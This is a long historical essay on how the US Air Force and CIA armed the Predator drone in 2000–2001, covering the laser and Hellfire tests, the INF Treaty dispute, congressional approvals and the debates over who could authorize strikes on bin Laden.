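# The Arming of the Predator Drone, 2000–2001, as a Case of Incremental Weaponization

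## What was the Predator before 2000, and had anyone planned to arm it?

On 7 October 2001, the first night of the US war in Afghanistan, an Air Force crew fired a missile from a Predator drone after following the Taliban leader, Mullah Mohammed Omar, to a compound in the countryside. The crew sat in a ground control station in the parking lot of CIA headquarters in Langley, Virginia. The missile destroyed a vehicle and killed a couple of men, presumably Omar's bodyguards, according to the journalist Richard Whittle's *Predator's Big Safari* (2011). No Predator had fired a weapon in combat before, and US forces had used the slow propeller aircraft almost entirely for surveillance. People who write about autonomous weapons cite the case because a surveillance machine became a lethal one through a series of small changes, each of which its backers could present as a modest extension of the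 last. They expect machines to gain the power to choose targets through a similar series of changes.

This pattern is called incremental weaponization, a phrase that can cover two different changes. Engineers can add a weapon to a machine that people still control, or they can program the weapon to make a decision that a person used to make.

Human control over a weapon comes in three degrees. When a human is in the loop, a person must approve each attack. When a human is on the loop, the machine attacks by itself and a person can only veto the attack. When humans are out of the loop, nobody has any part in the attack. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once somebody has activated it, so a weapon that does this is still autonomous even if a supervisor can stop it.

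The Predator gained a weapon in 2000 and 2001, but it was still far from being able to decide for itself whether to attack. A crew flew it and guided its missile, and General Tommy Franks, who commanded the war, ordered the shot. Whittle reports that in 2009 Air Force planners predicted that by 2047 drones would be able to make that decision themselves.

### An aircraft for watching

The Predator's design goes back to Abraham Karem, an Israeli engineer who moved to California in 1977. Smithsonian magazine's *The Man Who Invented the Predator* traces it to the Albatross, a 200-pound drone that Karem and two colleagues built in a garage. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, calculated that the Albatross could stay up for 56 hours. In 1985 DARPA contracted with Karem for a larger drone, Amber, largely with Navy money, and in 1988 an Amber flew for 38 hours. The armed services declined to buy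 it. Karem's company went bankrupt, and in 1990 a California firm, General Atomics, bought its remains and hired Karem and eight of his people. The purchase included the Gnat-750, a simpler version of Amber that Karem had meant to export.

The CIA became a customer because of the war in Bosnia. Strickland, a CIA officer who worked on the project, explains in the memoir *The Early Evolution of the Predator Drone* that satellites could cover the country for only a few minutes a day. So the agency's director, James Woolsey, wanted an aircraft that could stay over one place for hours with a video camera. The CIA bought two Gnats and flew them over Bosnia, relaying their signals through a piloted motor glider because the ground station could not reach them directly.

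The military wanted a more capable drone. The National Security Archive's *Predator* (2014), a set of released documents with notes from Whittle's research, includes the memo of 12 July 1993 in which John Deutch, an under secretary of defense, ordered it. His requirements were for a camera platform. The drone had to fly 500 miles from its launch point, stay over a target area for at least 24 hours at 15,000 to 25,000 feet, and carry 400 to 500 pounds of sensors. It also had to send back pictures while its crew flew it by satellite. General Atomics won a $31.7 million contract in January 1994, Karem enlarged the Gnat's nose to hold a satellite antenna, and the first Predator flew that July.

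The surveillance version of the Predator, the RQ-1, was 27 feet long, with thin wings spanning 49 feet, and weighed less than an economy car. A four-cylinder piston engine turned a propeller at the tail. The aircraft cruised at 80 knots, about 90 miles an hour, and had a top speed of 120 knots. A turret under the fuselage held a daylight video camera and an infrared camera for use in the dark. From the ground, a pilot flew the aircraft while a sensor operator worked the cameras.

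In March 1996 Army crews began flying Predators over Bosnia from a base in Hungary. In April Defense Secretary William Perry made the Air Force the lead service for operating them, and in September one of its squadrons took over the flights. Within a month an Air Force pilot crashed one of the three aircraft there. Army commanders complained that the Predator flew too rarely to help them much, and the Army's vice chief of staff called its support "less than satisfactory".

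General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force chief of staff, had fought for the aircraft anyway. His last reconnaissance jets were retiring, and he saw a gap that satellites could not fill. In 1997 Congress directed the Navy to give up its remaining authority over the program, and in April 1998 the Pentagon placed it under Big Safari, an Air Force office that had modified aircraft quickly, and often secretly, since the 1950s. Big Safari could skip most of the studies, reviews and formal tests that slow ordinary procurement, and its staff aimed for what they called "the 80 percent solution". Whittle reasonably treats this transfer as the start of the Predator's transformation, since Big Safari's job was to change aircraft fast.

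Few outsiders expected much of the Predator. In June 2000 Colonel Thomas Ehrhard, a leading Air Force expert on drones, wrote that the program's "many combat limitations" left its long-term viability in question. The Air Force then owned 16 Predators. It eventually received 268 and, according to HistoryNet (2024), did not retire the type until March 2018.

### What a laser adds

One of Big Safari's first changes, for the Kosovo war of 1999, was to fit a few Predators with a laser designator, which marks a target for a guided weapon. The operator points a narrow, invisible beam at the target, and some of the light scatters off the surface. A seeker in the nose of the missile or bomb detects the scattered light, and the weapon's fins steer it toward the spot. The weapon cannot recognize the target and follows the spot wherever it moves, so the operator has to hold the beam on the target until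 impact. The laser can be on the aircraft that fires, on another aircraft, or in the hands of a soldier on the ground.

The name of the Hellfire, the Army anti-tank missile that the Air Force later chose for the Predator, is short for Heliborne-Launched Fire-and-Forget Missile, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Hellfire Meets Predator*. Because the missile was laser-guided, however, a crew could turn its attention elsewhere after firing only if someone else kept a laser on the target.

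The crew of a drone with a laser designator picks the exact point where another aircraft's bomb will land, so the drone does a good part of a weapon's job before it carries any missile. Even without the laser, the Predator's official role was close to attacking because it included finding targets. FAS's *RQ-1 Predator MAE UAV* quotes the Air Force's description of the RQ-1's role as "reconnaissance, surveillance and target acquisition".

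### Earlier plans to arm drones

The idea of an armed drone was much older than the Predator. On 14 December 1971, at Edwards Air Force Base in California, an Air Force test squadron fired a television-guided Maverick missile from a modified Firebee, a jet-powered target drone. Air & Space Magazine calls this the first launch of an air-to-ground missile from a remotely piloted aircraft. The Air Force later tried a glide bomb, but it put neither weapon into service on a drone, and its interest in drones faded as US involvement in Vietnam ended. The Navy had gone further with its DASH drone helicopter, which carried torpedoes and nuclear depth bombs, but it never used these weapons in combat and cancelled the program in 1971.

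The CIA's attempt is less clear. In 1986 Duane Clarridge, the first head of the agency's Counterterrorist Center, had a secret drone project called the Eagle Program. *The Origins of the Drone Program* (Fuller, 2018) describes a prototype with an infrared camera and a quiet wooden propeller, meant to find American hostages in Beirut and able to fire small rockets at targets chosen in advance. Clarridge also described a cruder plan to turn the drone into a flying bomb by loading it with 200 pounds of plastic explosive and 100 pounds of ball bearings.

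Nearly all of this comes from Clarridge. *Innovation, technology and security* (Vincent, 2019), a doctoral thesis on the Predator's development, reviews the evidence. Clarridge's memoir mentions five "operational" devices in 1986, and he later told the journalist Steve Coll that they were pilotless drones. Coll found no earlier published account, although other CIA officials corroborated the story. When Fuller asked for the records, the CIA refused. It seems safe to accept that the Counterterrorist Center wanted an armed drone and built something. How well it worked is unknown, and the agency never deployed it because Clarridge lost his job in the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran and aid to Nicaraguan rebels.

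Before General Atomics acquired Karem's designs, its owners, the brothers Neal and Linden Blue, had their engineers develop a "kamikaze" drone that would steer by GPS. Fuller says the Blues wanted to destroy fuel stores in Sandinista Nicaragua while letting the US government deny involvement, whereas the National Security Archive stresses Neal Blue's wish to help NATO deter a Soviet invasion. Vincent reports both motives, and the Blues may have had both. The company showed the drone, called Predator, at a San Diego air show in 1988 and advertised it as a "low cost weapon system" that could carry guided munitions, cluster weapons or an explosive warhead. The project failed, and the later aircraft took its name but was developed from Karem's designs.

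Thomas Cassidy, the retired admiral who ran the firm's aircraft business, told Whittle that from the earliest days he and his colleagues had wanted the new Predator to do whatever airplanes do, including carry weapons. For that reason the wings had hardpoints, reinforced places where a load can hang. Cassidy was speaking years after the drone had become famous for its missiles, and he had every reason to sound far-sighted. But the hardpoints did exist, so the company had left room for weapons, though it hadn't designed the aircraft around any particular one. Each hardpoint could hold at most 100 pounds, which left almost nothing for a launcher once a 98-pound Hellfire was in place.

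The most explicit proposal came from Congress. In 1996 the House of Representatives passed a defense bill containing $10 million to demonstrate guided weapons on a Predator or one of two other drones, using an existing laser designator. Its sponsor, the Pennsylvania Republican Curt Weldon, called weapons "the next logical step" for the technology. The Pentagon, including the office that funded its reconnaissance drones, opposed the provision, and House and Senate negotiators dropped it. Whittle cites a letter Weldon wrote eight years later but gives no Pentagon account of why it objected. One possible reason is that Congress had limited the Pentagon's joint drone office to "nonlethal" drones after the INF Treaty of 1987 put the legality of armed ones in doubt.

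Fogleman may have had similar thoughts. Schneider and Macdonald, who present a podcast on unmanned weapons for the Hoover Institution, say that Fogleman and other leaders had "played with the idea of arming the Predator" despite resistance in the services. They wrongly date the arming to after the attacks of 11 September 2001; the Air Force began the work in 2000.

Whether the Predator was ever purely a surveillance machine depends on whose intentions count. The Pentagon ordered and used it for surveillance and turned down a chance to arm it, but its manufacturer had been trying to sell an armed drone since 1988. This history weakens any account in which an unarmed surveillance aircraft gradually became a weapon without anyone foreseeing it. Weldon had named the aircraft, the type of weapon and the means of guidance four years before the Air Force acted.

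### The CIA's old aim or a general's new one

Historians disagree about which of these earlier ambitions, if any, produced the armed Predator. Christopher Fuller, a historian at the University of Southampton, credits the CIA's counterterrorism officials of the 1980s and their allies in the Reagan administration. He argues that they wanted to kill terrorists abroad before they struck, but that the means they had were terrible. In 1985, Lebanese agents recruited by the CIA set off a car bomb in Beirut that missed its target and killed more than 80 people. The air raid on Libya a year later killed 37 civilians. An armed drone offered an option between an air raid and an assassin's bullet. In his 2014 doctoral thesis, *The eagle comes home to roost*, Fuller calls the later drone campaign the "embodiment of America's long-term counterterrorism goal".

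There is some continuity of people, since Charles Allen, who led the CIA's effort to locate the Beirut hostages in 1986, pressed in 2000 to use the Predator to look for Osama bin Laden. The continuity of hardware is much weaker. Vincent points out that Fuller's identification of the Eagle drone with Karem's Amber relies on a loose paraphrase of Clarridge, who wrote that the Army had spent $900 million on a "similar" device, which Fuller treats as the same one. The dates also fit poorly, since Clarridge claimed five working drones by April 1986 and the known flight tests of Amber began that November. Vincent does not rule out earlier prototypes. Even so, Karem had started work on the Albatross before the Counterterrorist Center existed, and the drones that the CIA bought for Bosnia carried cameras.

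Whittle traces the plan to arm the Predator to an Air Force general, John Jumper. Jumper commanded US air forces in Europe during the Kosovo war, when pilots struggled to find and hit moving vehicles. On 1 May 2000, by then head of Air Combat Command, he sent a cable, now held by the National Security Archive, announcing the intention to arm the Predator. This was almost two months before the CIA's director, George Tenet, agreed to fly even unarmed Predators over Afghanistan. Whittle uses this chronology to dispute P. W. Singer's account in *Wired for War*, that the CIA armed its Predators first and the Air Force followed. A reader might discount Whittle's 2011 paper a little, because an institute of the Air Force Association published it and its preface celebrates what airmen achieved, but the dated cable is strong evidence for his chronology.

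Fuller does not really contest the point. His 2018 essay describes the armed Predator as something "the Air Force was developing", and it records that the Counterterrorist Center's staff at first resisted using even the unarmed drone. Fuller argues that Iran-Contra and a decade of budget cuts had made the agency timid, and that President Bush restored the old aim after 11 September by authorizing it to kill listed terrorists. This plausibly explains why the government wanted to hunt individuals with the weapon once it existed, but there is far better evidence that the weapon existed because of Jumper's frustration over Kosovo. The two motives soon merged. Whittle thinks the sudden hurry to finish arming the drone in the summer of 2000 probably came from the White House, where officials were looking for a way to reach bin Laden.

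## How did the Air Force turn it into a weapon?

### A laser for Kosovo

The work began with the trouble pilots had identifying targets in the NATO air war over Kosovo, from March to June 1999. NATO kept most of its warplanes above 15,000 feet, out of range of Serb missiles, and political leaders wanted pilots to verify each target before they bombed it. Pilots could see very little from that height, often through cloud. A Predator could fly below the cloud without risking a crew, and controllers at the allied air operations center in Vicenza, Italy, watched its video. The pilots couldn't see the video, so the controllers had to describe each target by radio. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Predator Grew Teeth* (2009) describes pilots looking for a building with an orange roof in an area full of orange roofs.

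General Jumper suggested fitting the Predator with a laser designator. General Michael Ryan, the Air Force chief of staff, took up the idea, and on 14 April the service's acquisition office gave Big Safari three weeks to do it. As Whittle recounts, Big Safari found a 162-pound turret that Raytheon was making for Navy helicopters. It had a laser and an infrared camera but no daylight camera, and engineers installed it in place of the Predator's usual turret. On 4 May, a day before the deadline, a Predator marked targets over a Nevada test range. Its nose gear then collapsed on landing and disabled the turret. Ryan got the Navy to release four more turrets, and on 12 May fighters dropped four bombs at targets that a second Predator had marked. Three hit, and the fourth malfunctioned.

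The team called the project WILD Predator, for Wartime Integrated Laser Designator. Two of the aircraft reached Bosnia on 23 May, and the team spent the next ten days dealing with technical problems. On 2 June a sensor operator followed a Serb military vehicle to a garage or barn and held the laser on the building while an A-10 attack jet bombed it. Serbia accepted peace terms the next day, so the team had almost no time to show how well the laser worked in combat.

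Air Combat Command, which equips and trains the Air Force's combat units, had declined responsibility for the two aircraft, and Big Safari had to borrow crews to fly them. When the aircraft returned to Nevada, the command removed the lasers, stored them and put the standard turrets back, because a laser was not an official requirement for the Predator or, as Jumper later put it, was "not part of the program". The swap also gave crews their daylight camera back. Jumper found out in February 2000, the month he took over the command, when he asked his staff what had happened to the lasers. He was furious, and he now had the authority to reverse the decision. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he called for lasers on the whole fleet.

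This reversal is evidence against the idea that each step in arming the Predator made the next hard to resist. The laser had worked in combat, yet within months the Air Force went back to an aircraft used only for surveillance. Nobody seems to have objected to the laser in principle; ordinary procedure was enough to remove it. The work resumed because a general who remembered Kosovo happened to take charge of the command that had stopped it.

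### Choosing a missile

Major General Michael Kostelnik, who ran the Air Force's weapons development center in Florida, had a different reason for arming the Predator. His center was working on a 250-pound satellite-guided bomb called the Small Smart Bomb. He had found little support for the bomb and wanted an aircraft to demonstrate it. In March 2000, a thunderstorm delayed Jumper's departure from a conference, and Kostelnik's deputy used the time to brief him on dropping the bomb from a Predator. Jumper liked the idea but offered no new money.

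On 1 May Jumper's headquarters sent the message that announced the arming. It first explained that Air Combat Command would now use the Predator to find targets and mark them with lasers for other aircraft, and that the old idea of it as "just a reconnaissance surveillance target acquisition asset" no longer applied. It then called weapons "the next logical step", the phrase that Congressman Weldon had used in 1996. Weapons were the next step only if the Predator already had the laser-marking role, which Jumper was restoring.

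In June the Air Force gave the project to Big Safari instead of Kostelnik. On 21 June Colonel Robert Dehnert, who directed reconnaissance programs at the service's aircraft development center in Ohio, briefed Jumper on three weapons. The first, the Small Smart Bomb, existed only as a single test example, and production in quantity was six or seven years away. It was also too heavy, if Air & Space Forces Magazine is right that the Predator could carry no more than 175 pounds of missile and rails. The second, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, was a 100-pound cruise missile intended to attack without a person guiding it. It was technically risky and would not enter production before 2007.

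The 98-pound Hellfire was immediately available. Army helicopters had fired it in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army had more than 11,000 in stock, according to Air & Space Magazine. Dehnert's briefing put the cost of fitting it to the Predator at $485,000. The Navy had also begun arming helicopters with Hellfires, using the same Raytheon turret that Big Safari had borrowed for Kosovo. In that respect, the laser project made the next step easier, even though the lasers had gone into storage.

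Dehnert's last slide proposed the Small Smart Bomb, partly because it would keep the Army out of the project, but Jumper told Big Safari to plan for the Hellfire. The recorded reasons were practical: weight, proof in combat and supply. An autonomous weapon had also been considered, but it was rejected because it was years from being ready. The Hellfire needs someone to keep a laser on the target, but the Air Force had not set out to preserve human control.

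Jumper had settled on the Hellfire about three months before a Predator first filmed a man whom analysts took for Osama bin Laden, in September 2000. Yet Air & Space Forces Magazine says Jumper was also motivated by knowing of Predator video that almost certainly showed bin Laden, and of a cruise missile strike that had arrived too late.

### Three million dollars

On 13 July Dehnert returned with two plans. One would take nine months and cost $1.3 million, with "medium technical risk". The other would take three months and cost $1.5 million, with high risk and disruption to Big Safari's other Predator work. Partway through the briefing, Jumper asked Thomas Cassidy of General Atomics what he thought. The two men went into Jumper's office, where Cassidy offered to do the job in two months for $2 million. Jumper agreed, telephoned Ryan, and returned to tell the room that Big Safari would carry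 out both plans. It would get $3 million, $200,000 more than their combined cost, and Ryan was to find the money.

Air & Space Forces Magazine gives a more dramatic account, in which the first estimate was five years and about $15 million, and the team finished 61 days after Jumper's challenge, having spent $2.9 million. Whittle's account of the estimates is more reliable because it rests on Dehnert's dated briefings. The spending figure is plausible, but the timing is doubtful because seven months passed between Jumper's decision and the first live shot from the air. The 61 days may have been counted from 22 December 2000, because legal reviews held up the work until then and the live shot came exactly 61 days later.

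Colonel Ehrhard had called the Predator a $600 million program in his June 2000 critique, so Jumper's $3 million was half of one percent of that. *Military Innovation in the Third Age of U.S. Unmanned Aviation, 1991–2015* (Grant, 2020) lists budgets for the Predator's demonstration phase totaling $114 million for 1995 to 1997 alone. At $3 million, a general could start the project with one telephone call, though Congress still had to consent.

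Large-scale funding came only after the armed Predator had been used in war. In July 2001, according to the National Security Archive, the Air Force moved another $2.275 million from other programs, officially to modify two more aircraft and work out tactics. Once the fighting in Afghanistan had begun, Congress approved $167.6 million to put new turrets and Hellfires on the existing fleet and to buy four more Predators. Whittle told Holland Michel, in *The Drone That Started It All*, that the armed Predator had until then been only an experiment for the Air Force. On 12 December 2001 Jumper, by now chief of staff, approved a requirement to arm every Predator, whereas the 1999 laser had never been a requirement.

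### Would a launch wreck the aircraft?

A week after Jumper's decision, Big Safari's director, William Grimes, asked the Army's Hellfire experts whether a Predator could fire the missile "without knocking it out of the sky". Nobody was sure. Army engineers had built the Hellfire for helicopters, and a Predator weighed at most 2,250 pounds at takeoff, according to NDIA's *Predator Precision Weapons Integration and Testing* (2006), a set of slides from a defense industry forum.

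One danger was that launching a Hellfire might tear off the Predator's wing. A spring on the launcher rail holds the missile in place until the rocket motor pushes hard enough to free it, which takes 600 pounds of force on a standard launcher. Until then, the rocket pulls on the wing. On a Predator, that pull would have been more than a quarter of the aircraft's maximum weight, applied well out to one side, so the engineers had to reduce the release force to about 235 pounds.

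They also worried about the exhaust plume, which reached temperatures as high as 1,050 degrees Fahrenheit and might have damaged the wing, tail or fuselage, all made of composite material. Air Force engineers in Ohio calculated that the missile would be 16 feet beyond the Predator's nose within a quarter of a second. They found that the tail would reach no more than 440 degrees and the wing and fuselage only 170, and that the change in air pressure would do no harm. General Atomics ran its own analyses and concluded that a launch would neither break the aircraft nor throw it into a spin.

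General Atomics also designed new ribs and brackets so that the wings could hold launchers and missiles. The engineers derived a single-rail launcher from the standard one, which held four missiles and weighed 145 pounds empty. They had to connect the missile to the Predator's flight computer and adapt its software for higher launches, because helicopters fired Hellfires from below 2,000 feet and Predators normally flew at about 15,000. Meanwhile, Raytheon was developing a turret that combined the laser with both daylight and infrared cameras, so crews would no longer have to give one up for the other.

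### The test shots

The first launch took place on the ground, on 23 January 2001, at the Navy's China Lake range in California. The team chained a Predator to a concrete pad on top of a small mountain and fired a missile without a live warhead at a tank three miles away. The Predator's new turret wasn't ready, so a soldiers' laser on the ground marked the tank. The missile hit the tank's turret, and the Predator stayed in one piece.

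On 16 February, over a range near Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, the same aircraft, number 3034, fired an inert Hellfire, the first missile launched from a Predator in flight. A laser on the ground again marked the target, and the missile struck within about six inches of the center of the tank's turret. Flight International reported that a second inert shot on 21 February was followed the same day by the first live one. For the live shot, the crew marked the tank with the Predator's own laser from 2,000 feet and hit it. The test was still an easy one because the tank was stationary, the height suited a helicopter missile, and the crew controlled the aircraft by direct radio instead of satellite.

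Before the flights, the Air Force told Flight International that it planned to go straight from a low shot at a stationary target to a shot from 15,000 feet at a moving target, with the crew out of direct radio range. Instead, it postponed the harder shots to a second phase, which the acquisition office approved on 16 March. Between 22 and 31 May, the team fired a newer model of Hellfire at China Lake from increasing altitudes, up to 15,000 feet. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that problems arose once the shots reached 12,000 feet, and that the Air Force then decided not to fire above 10,000 feet. If so, a Predator had to descend from its usual altitude to attack.

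The NDIA slides call this series an "incremental build-up". "Incremental" here refers to the ordinary test practice of adding a few difficulties at a time, so that a failure does little damage and its cause is easy to find. The small steps did not hide the project's aim, since the trade press reported the shots in advance and General Atomics issued a news release about the first one in flight.

The Hellfire could hit tanks, but it was less effective at killing people inside a building. In separate tests that spring and summer, Hellfires fired into a small adobe building went through the wall and into the ground, and anyone who was not very close to the explosion would probably have survived. Big Safari asked the Army's experts whether they could modify the warhead. The aircraft also had problems. After trials of the surveillance version in October 2000, the Pentagon's testing office judged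 the Predator "not operationally effective or suitable".

### Flying it from Virginia

To attack from the other side of the world, the Air Force also needed a new communications link, which Whittle considers as important as the missile. A Predator crew normally worked near the airfield, using direct radio for takeoff and landing and a satellite once the aircraft was about 150 miles away. During the search for bin Laden in September 2000, a consultant to Big Safari, whom Whittle calls Werner to protect his identity, divided this work between two places. A small team in Uzbekistan launched and landed the drone. The crew that flew it over Afghanistan sat at Ramstein Air Base in Germany, more than 3,000 miles away but still within the beam of a satellite over Southwest Asia.

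Controlling an armed Predator from Germany posed a legal problem, so in 2001 Werner worked out how to move the crew to the United States, even though the satellite's signal didn't reach that far. The crew's commands went by fiber-optic cable under the Atlantic to a ground station in Germany, then up to the satellite and down to the aircraft, and the video came back along the same route. Other experts insisted that it would never work. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force set the system up in five days in September 2001. That must refer to the final installation, because crews had been testing the system that summer.

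Slides by Bierbauer, Cooter and Marks (2021) show that the airlift of the Predators began on 12 September 2001 and that the first flight followed on 17 September. Mark Cooter had run the unit's operations in Germany in 2000. Grant puts aircraft 3034 over Afghanistan on 12 September, which is too early. The crew at Langley was now more than 6,000 miles from its aircraft. Regular Predator units kept deploying overseas with their aircraft for some months. Air Combat Command approved remote operation for them in May 2002, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *War From Afar*.

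## Which legal and political checks stood in the way, and what became of them?

### Consent from Congress

When General Jumper ordered the arming of the Predator in July 2000, the Air Force did not yet have permission to do the work. The Pentagon needs Congress's consent, known as New Start approval, to spend money on a project that earlier budgets did not describe. Air Force leaders were nervous about this rule because, as Whittle explains, members of Congress and journalists had severely criticized them in 1999 for failing to get such approvals.

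On 28 July the acquisition office told Big Safari to begin only engineering and analysis. On 30 August lawyers at the Air Force's materiel command forbade all "touch labor", or hands-on work, until Congress agreed. Big Safari stopped the whole project for ten days. Congressional leaders approved the work on 21 September, and the team could then start installing hardware.

The Air Force met this requirement, and its own lawyers enforced it against an impatient general. But the project was still small, and Colonel Dehnert's June briefing had presented its aim as only to show that a Predator could be armed. If congressional leaders heard the same description, they consented to a $3 million experiment and had little reason to think about a weapon for hunting individuals.

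### Was an armed Predator a cruise missile?

The INF Treaty was a harder problem. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges between about 300 and 3,400 miles. The treaty text (Reagan Library, 1987) defines a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays up by "aerodynamic lift", the upward force on a wing, for most of its flight. The ban applied to a ground-launched cruise missile that was "a weapon-delivery vehicle".

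By 2000 the "nonlethal" limit on the Pentagon's joint drone office probably no longer affected the Predator, because Congress had since transferred the aircraft to the Air Force. General Fogleman had sought the transfer for other reasons, but it seems to have removed a legal obstacle to arming the drone. The treaty still bound the whole government.

In 2000 the State Department's lawyers concluded that an armed Predator would be a ground-launched cruise missile, and so illegal. Emails released to Whittle and published by the National Security Archive show that the Air Force resisted the opinion. On 8 September Colonel James Clark, a troubleshooter for the chief of staff, forwarded a warning that it would be a "serious setback" for the Predator and for future combat drones, adding, "Sir we need help!" Later that month Jumper argued to General Ryan, the chief of staff, that the opinion should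 not be allowed "to stand or to ripen". Ryan agreed and thanked Jumper for volunteering to be "Your Junk Yard Dog" on the issue.

One of the treaty's counting rules may explain some of the alarm. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, once either side had tested or deployed a cruise missile for weapon delivery, every missile of that type counted as a weapon-delivery vehicle. If the Predator qualified as a cruise missile, a single test shot could have made the unarmed ones illegal too. Air & Space Magazine reports that the Air Force planned to have bought 48 Predators by the end of 2003.

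The decision belonged to the Compliance Review Group, a Pentagon committee that checked new weapons against arms control agreements. Until it ruled, Big Safari could not attach a missile to a complete Predator. So the engineers took the wings off and propped them on sawhorses. They ran wires from a launcher and test missile on one wing to the flight computer in the fuselage, and checked that the systems worked together. This let them continue work without assembling an armed aircraft. By 17 October they had done everything they could, and the project then waited nine and a half weeks. The wait probably delayed the project by less than that, since Raytheon did not expect to deliver the new laser turret until mid-December.

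Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism on the National Security Council staff, countered that the Predator was not a cruise missile. He had been a senior State Department official when the United States negotiated the treaty. A cruise missile by definition has a warhead, he said, and the Predator had none. It was a platform with landing gear, designed to return to base after a mission.

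On the treaty's definition alone, the State Department's lawyers had the better case. The definition does not mention a warhead or a one-way flight. The Predator was unmanned and self-propelled, flew on wings and took off from the ground. With a Hellfire under each wing, it also delivered weapons in any ordinary sense of the words.

Clarke could have found more support in the article on measuring range. It defined the range of a ground-launched cruise missile as the distance it could fly before its fuel ran out, measured "from the point of launch to the point of impact". That definition fits a machine that ends its flight by hitting something better than one that lands on a runway. The treaty's history also supports him. Its negotiators wanted to eliminate nuclear missiles in Europe, and a propeller aircraft with two anti-tank missiles was very different from the weapons that worried them.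 Both readings were defensible, but Clarke was hardly neutral, since he wanted the aircraft for the search for Osama bin Laden.

On 21 December 2000 Jacques Gansler, the under secretary of defense for acquisition, announced in a memo that the treaty permitted the armed Predator. He also cleared the X-45A, an experimental aircraft that the Air Force and DARPA were developing. The X-45A was the first American drone designed from the start to carry weapons. It flew in tests from 2002 to 2005 and never became an operational weapon.

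The pairing suggests that the Pentagon may have accepted a broad rule about reusable aircraft. An exception for surveillance aircraft later armed with missiles would not have covered the X-45A, but Clarke's argument would cover any drone designed to return. This remains a guess, because the government was still keeping the written justifications secret when the National Security Archive published the memo in 2014.

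A committee of the department that wanted the weapon reinterpreted the treaty to allow it. No one amended the treaty or asked Congress for an exemption.

Russia did not accept that reading. After the United States accused it in 2014 of violating the treaty, the Russian foreign ministry complained in return that American armed drones fell under the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Still Violating INF Treaty, U.S. Says*. Jon Wolfsthal, an official in the Obama administration, gave the American answer in the Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 19 No. 13*, saying "a UAV is a UAV. It is not a cruise missile." The quoted answer gives no reason for the distinction. The two governments still disagreed when the treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019.

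### Who could order a killing?

Meanwhile the armed Predator had acquired a purpose, the hunt for bin Laden, that Jumper did not have in mind when he announced it. In March 2000 President Clinton wrote in the margin of a memo that the United States could surely do better against bin Laden. Clarke used the comment to press for new ideas, which led to a plan to look for bin Laden with unarmed Predators. *From Threat to Threat*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, describes the CIA and the Pentagon arguing over who would pay until the White House made them share the cost.

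The flights over Afghanistan began on 7 September 2000, and officials rated ten of the 15 trial missions successful. The camera twice showed a tall man in white at a compound near Kandahar, and after the second sighting, on 28 September, analysts judged that he was probably bin Laden. Officials could do little with the sighting. George Tenet, the CIA director, testified that a cruise missile strike was four to six hours away and that the missile could not be redirected in flight (CNN, *Tenet Testifies Before 9/11 Commission*, 2004). Samuel Berger, Clinton's national security advisor, had already written that a verified location for bin Laden would not be enough without "some assurance he will remain in place".

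A drone with its own missile would make that kind of prediction unnecessary. The Air Force was already building one under Jumper's project, and Air Force and CIA officers began to discuss adapting it for this purpose, which made the CIA a prospective user. In December, Clarke included an armed Predator in the strategy he was preparing for the incoming Bush administration.

The CIA was divided over the Predator. Cofer Black, who ran its Counterterrorist Center, wanted the armed version so much that he opposed sending the unarmed one back to Afghanistan. The Taliban had spotted a Predator in the autumn of 2000 and sent up fighters, and Black feared that they would end the program by "parading a charred Predator in front of CNN". Condoleezza Rice, the new national security advisor, and her deputy, Stephen Hadley, went along with him and the Pentagon. The prospect of an armed Predator therefore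 helped to keep the unarmed one out of Afghanistan for most of 2001.

Tenet had doubts about the weapon itself. "This was new ground," he told the 9/11 Commission. He wanted to know what the chain of command would be, who would take the shot, and whether the country's leaders were comfortable with the CIA acting outside normal military command. Charles Allen, who was in charge of intelligence collection, recalled saying that he or the agency's executive director would happily pull the trigger. Tenet was appalled and told them that neither they nor he had the authority to do it. Fuller quotes him as arguing that it would be a "terrible mistake" for the CIA to fire the weapon, and connects this with a fear of returning to assassination.

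An order that Clinton signed in December 1999 allowed the CIA to use foreign proxies to capture bin Laden's lieutenants, with lethal force only if necessary. In March 2001, at Rice's request, the CIA drafted a broader document that would have authorized lethal action in a variety of situations. But Tenet argued that the administration should decide on its policy before the legal powers to carry it out. Hadley agreed and put the draft on hold.

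The CIA and the Pentagon also disagreed about money. A Predator cost about $3 million, and neither wanted to pay for one that crashed on a CIA mission. On 11 July Hadley directed them to deploy Predators "capable of being armed" by 1 September and to agree on sharing the costs by 1 August. Rice later said that his attempt to settle the matter failed and that she had to step in.

### What Congress heard in July

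On the day of Hadley's memo, the Air Force sent letters to ten key members of Congress describing the $2.275 million transfer as money "to complete the Hellfire demonstration" and to work out tactics. According to the National Security Archive's notes, the real purpose was to provide armed Predators for a possible mission to kill bin Laden. The next day the Air Force asked the Army for ten Hellfires and three launchers, to arrive within eight days.

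The letters described a possible killing mission as the completion of a demonstration, which is the clearest case in this history of officials presenting a large step as a small one. They were not exactly false, since the money did pay for modifying aircraft and crews did need tactics. The operation's secrecy is probably enough to explain the wording, so there is no need to assume that officials planned to hide an armed drone from Congress. Some of the ten may have known more from secret briefings, but a legislator who relied on the letter would not have known there was anything to debate.

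### The meeting of 4 September

On 1 August the Deputies Committee, made up of the second-ranking officials of the national security agencies, concluded that the CIA could legally kill bin Laden or one of his deputies with a Predator. It reasoned that such a strike would be self-defense and so would not violate the presidential order banning assassination. The committee left its superiors to decide who would pay, who would authorize a strike, and who would fire the missile.

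Accounts of what those superiors did on 4 September conflict. Fuller writes that President Bush agreed to deploy the armed Predator and deferred only the decision about who would fire. Whittle writes that officials were still divided over whether the CIA could legally use it, and agreed to resume unarmed flights while the Air Force finished its work. The 9/11 Commission interviewed several of the participants, so its account should settle most of the conflict. It describes a meeting of cabinet-level advisers. Rice concluded that the armed Predator was needed but not ready, that the military could consider it along with its other options, and that the CIA should consider flights for reconnaissance only. Tenet consulted his staff afterwards and told the agency to go ahead with the reconnaissance flights.

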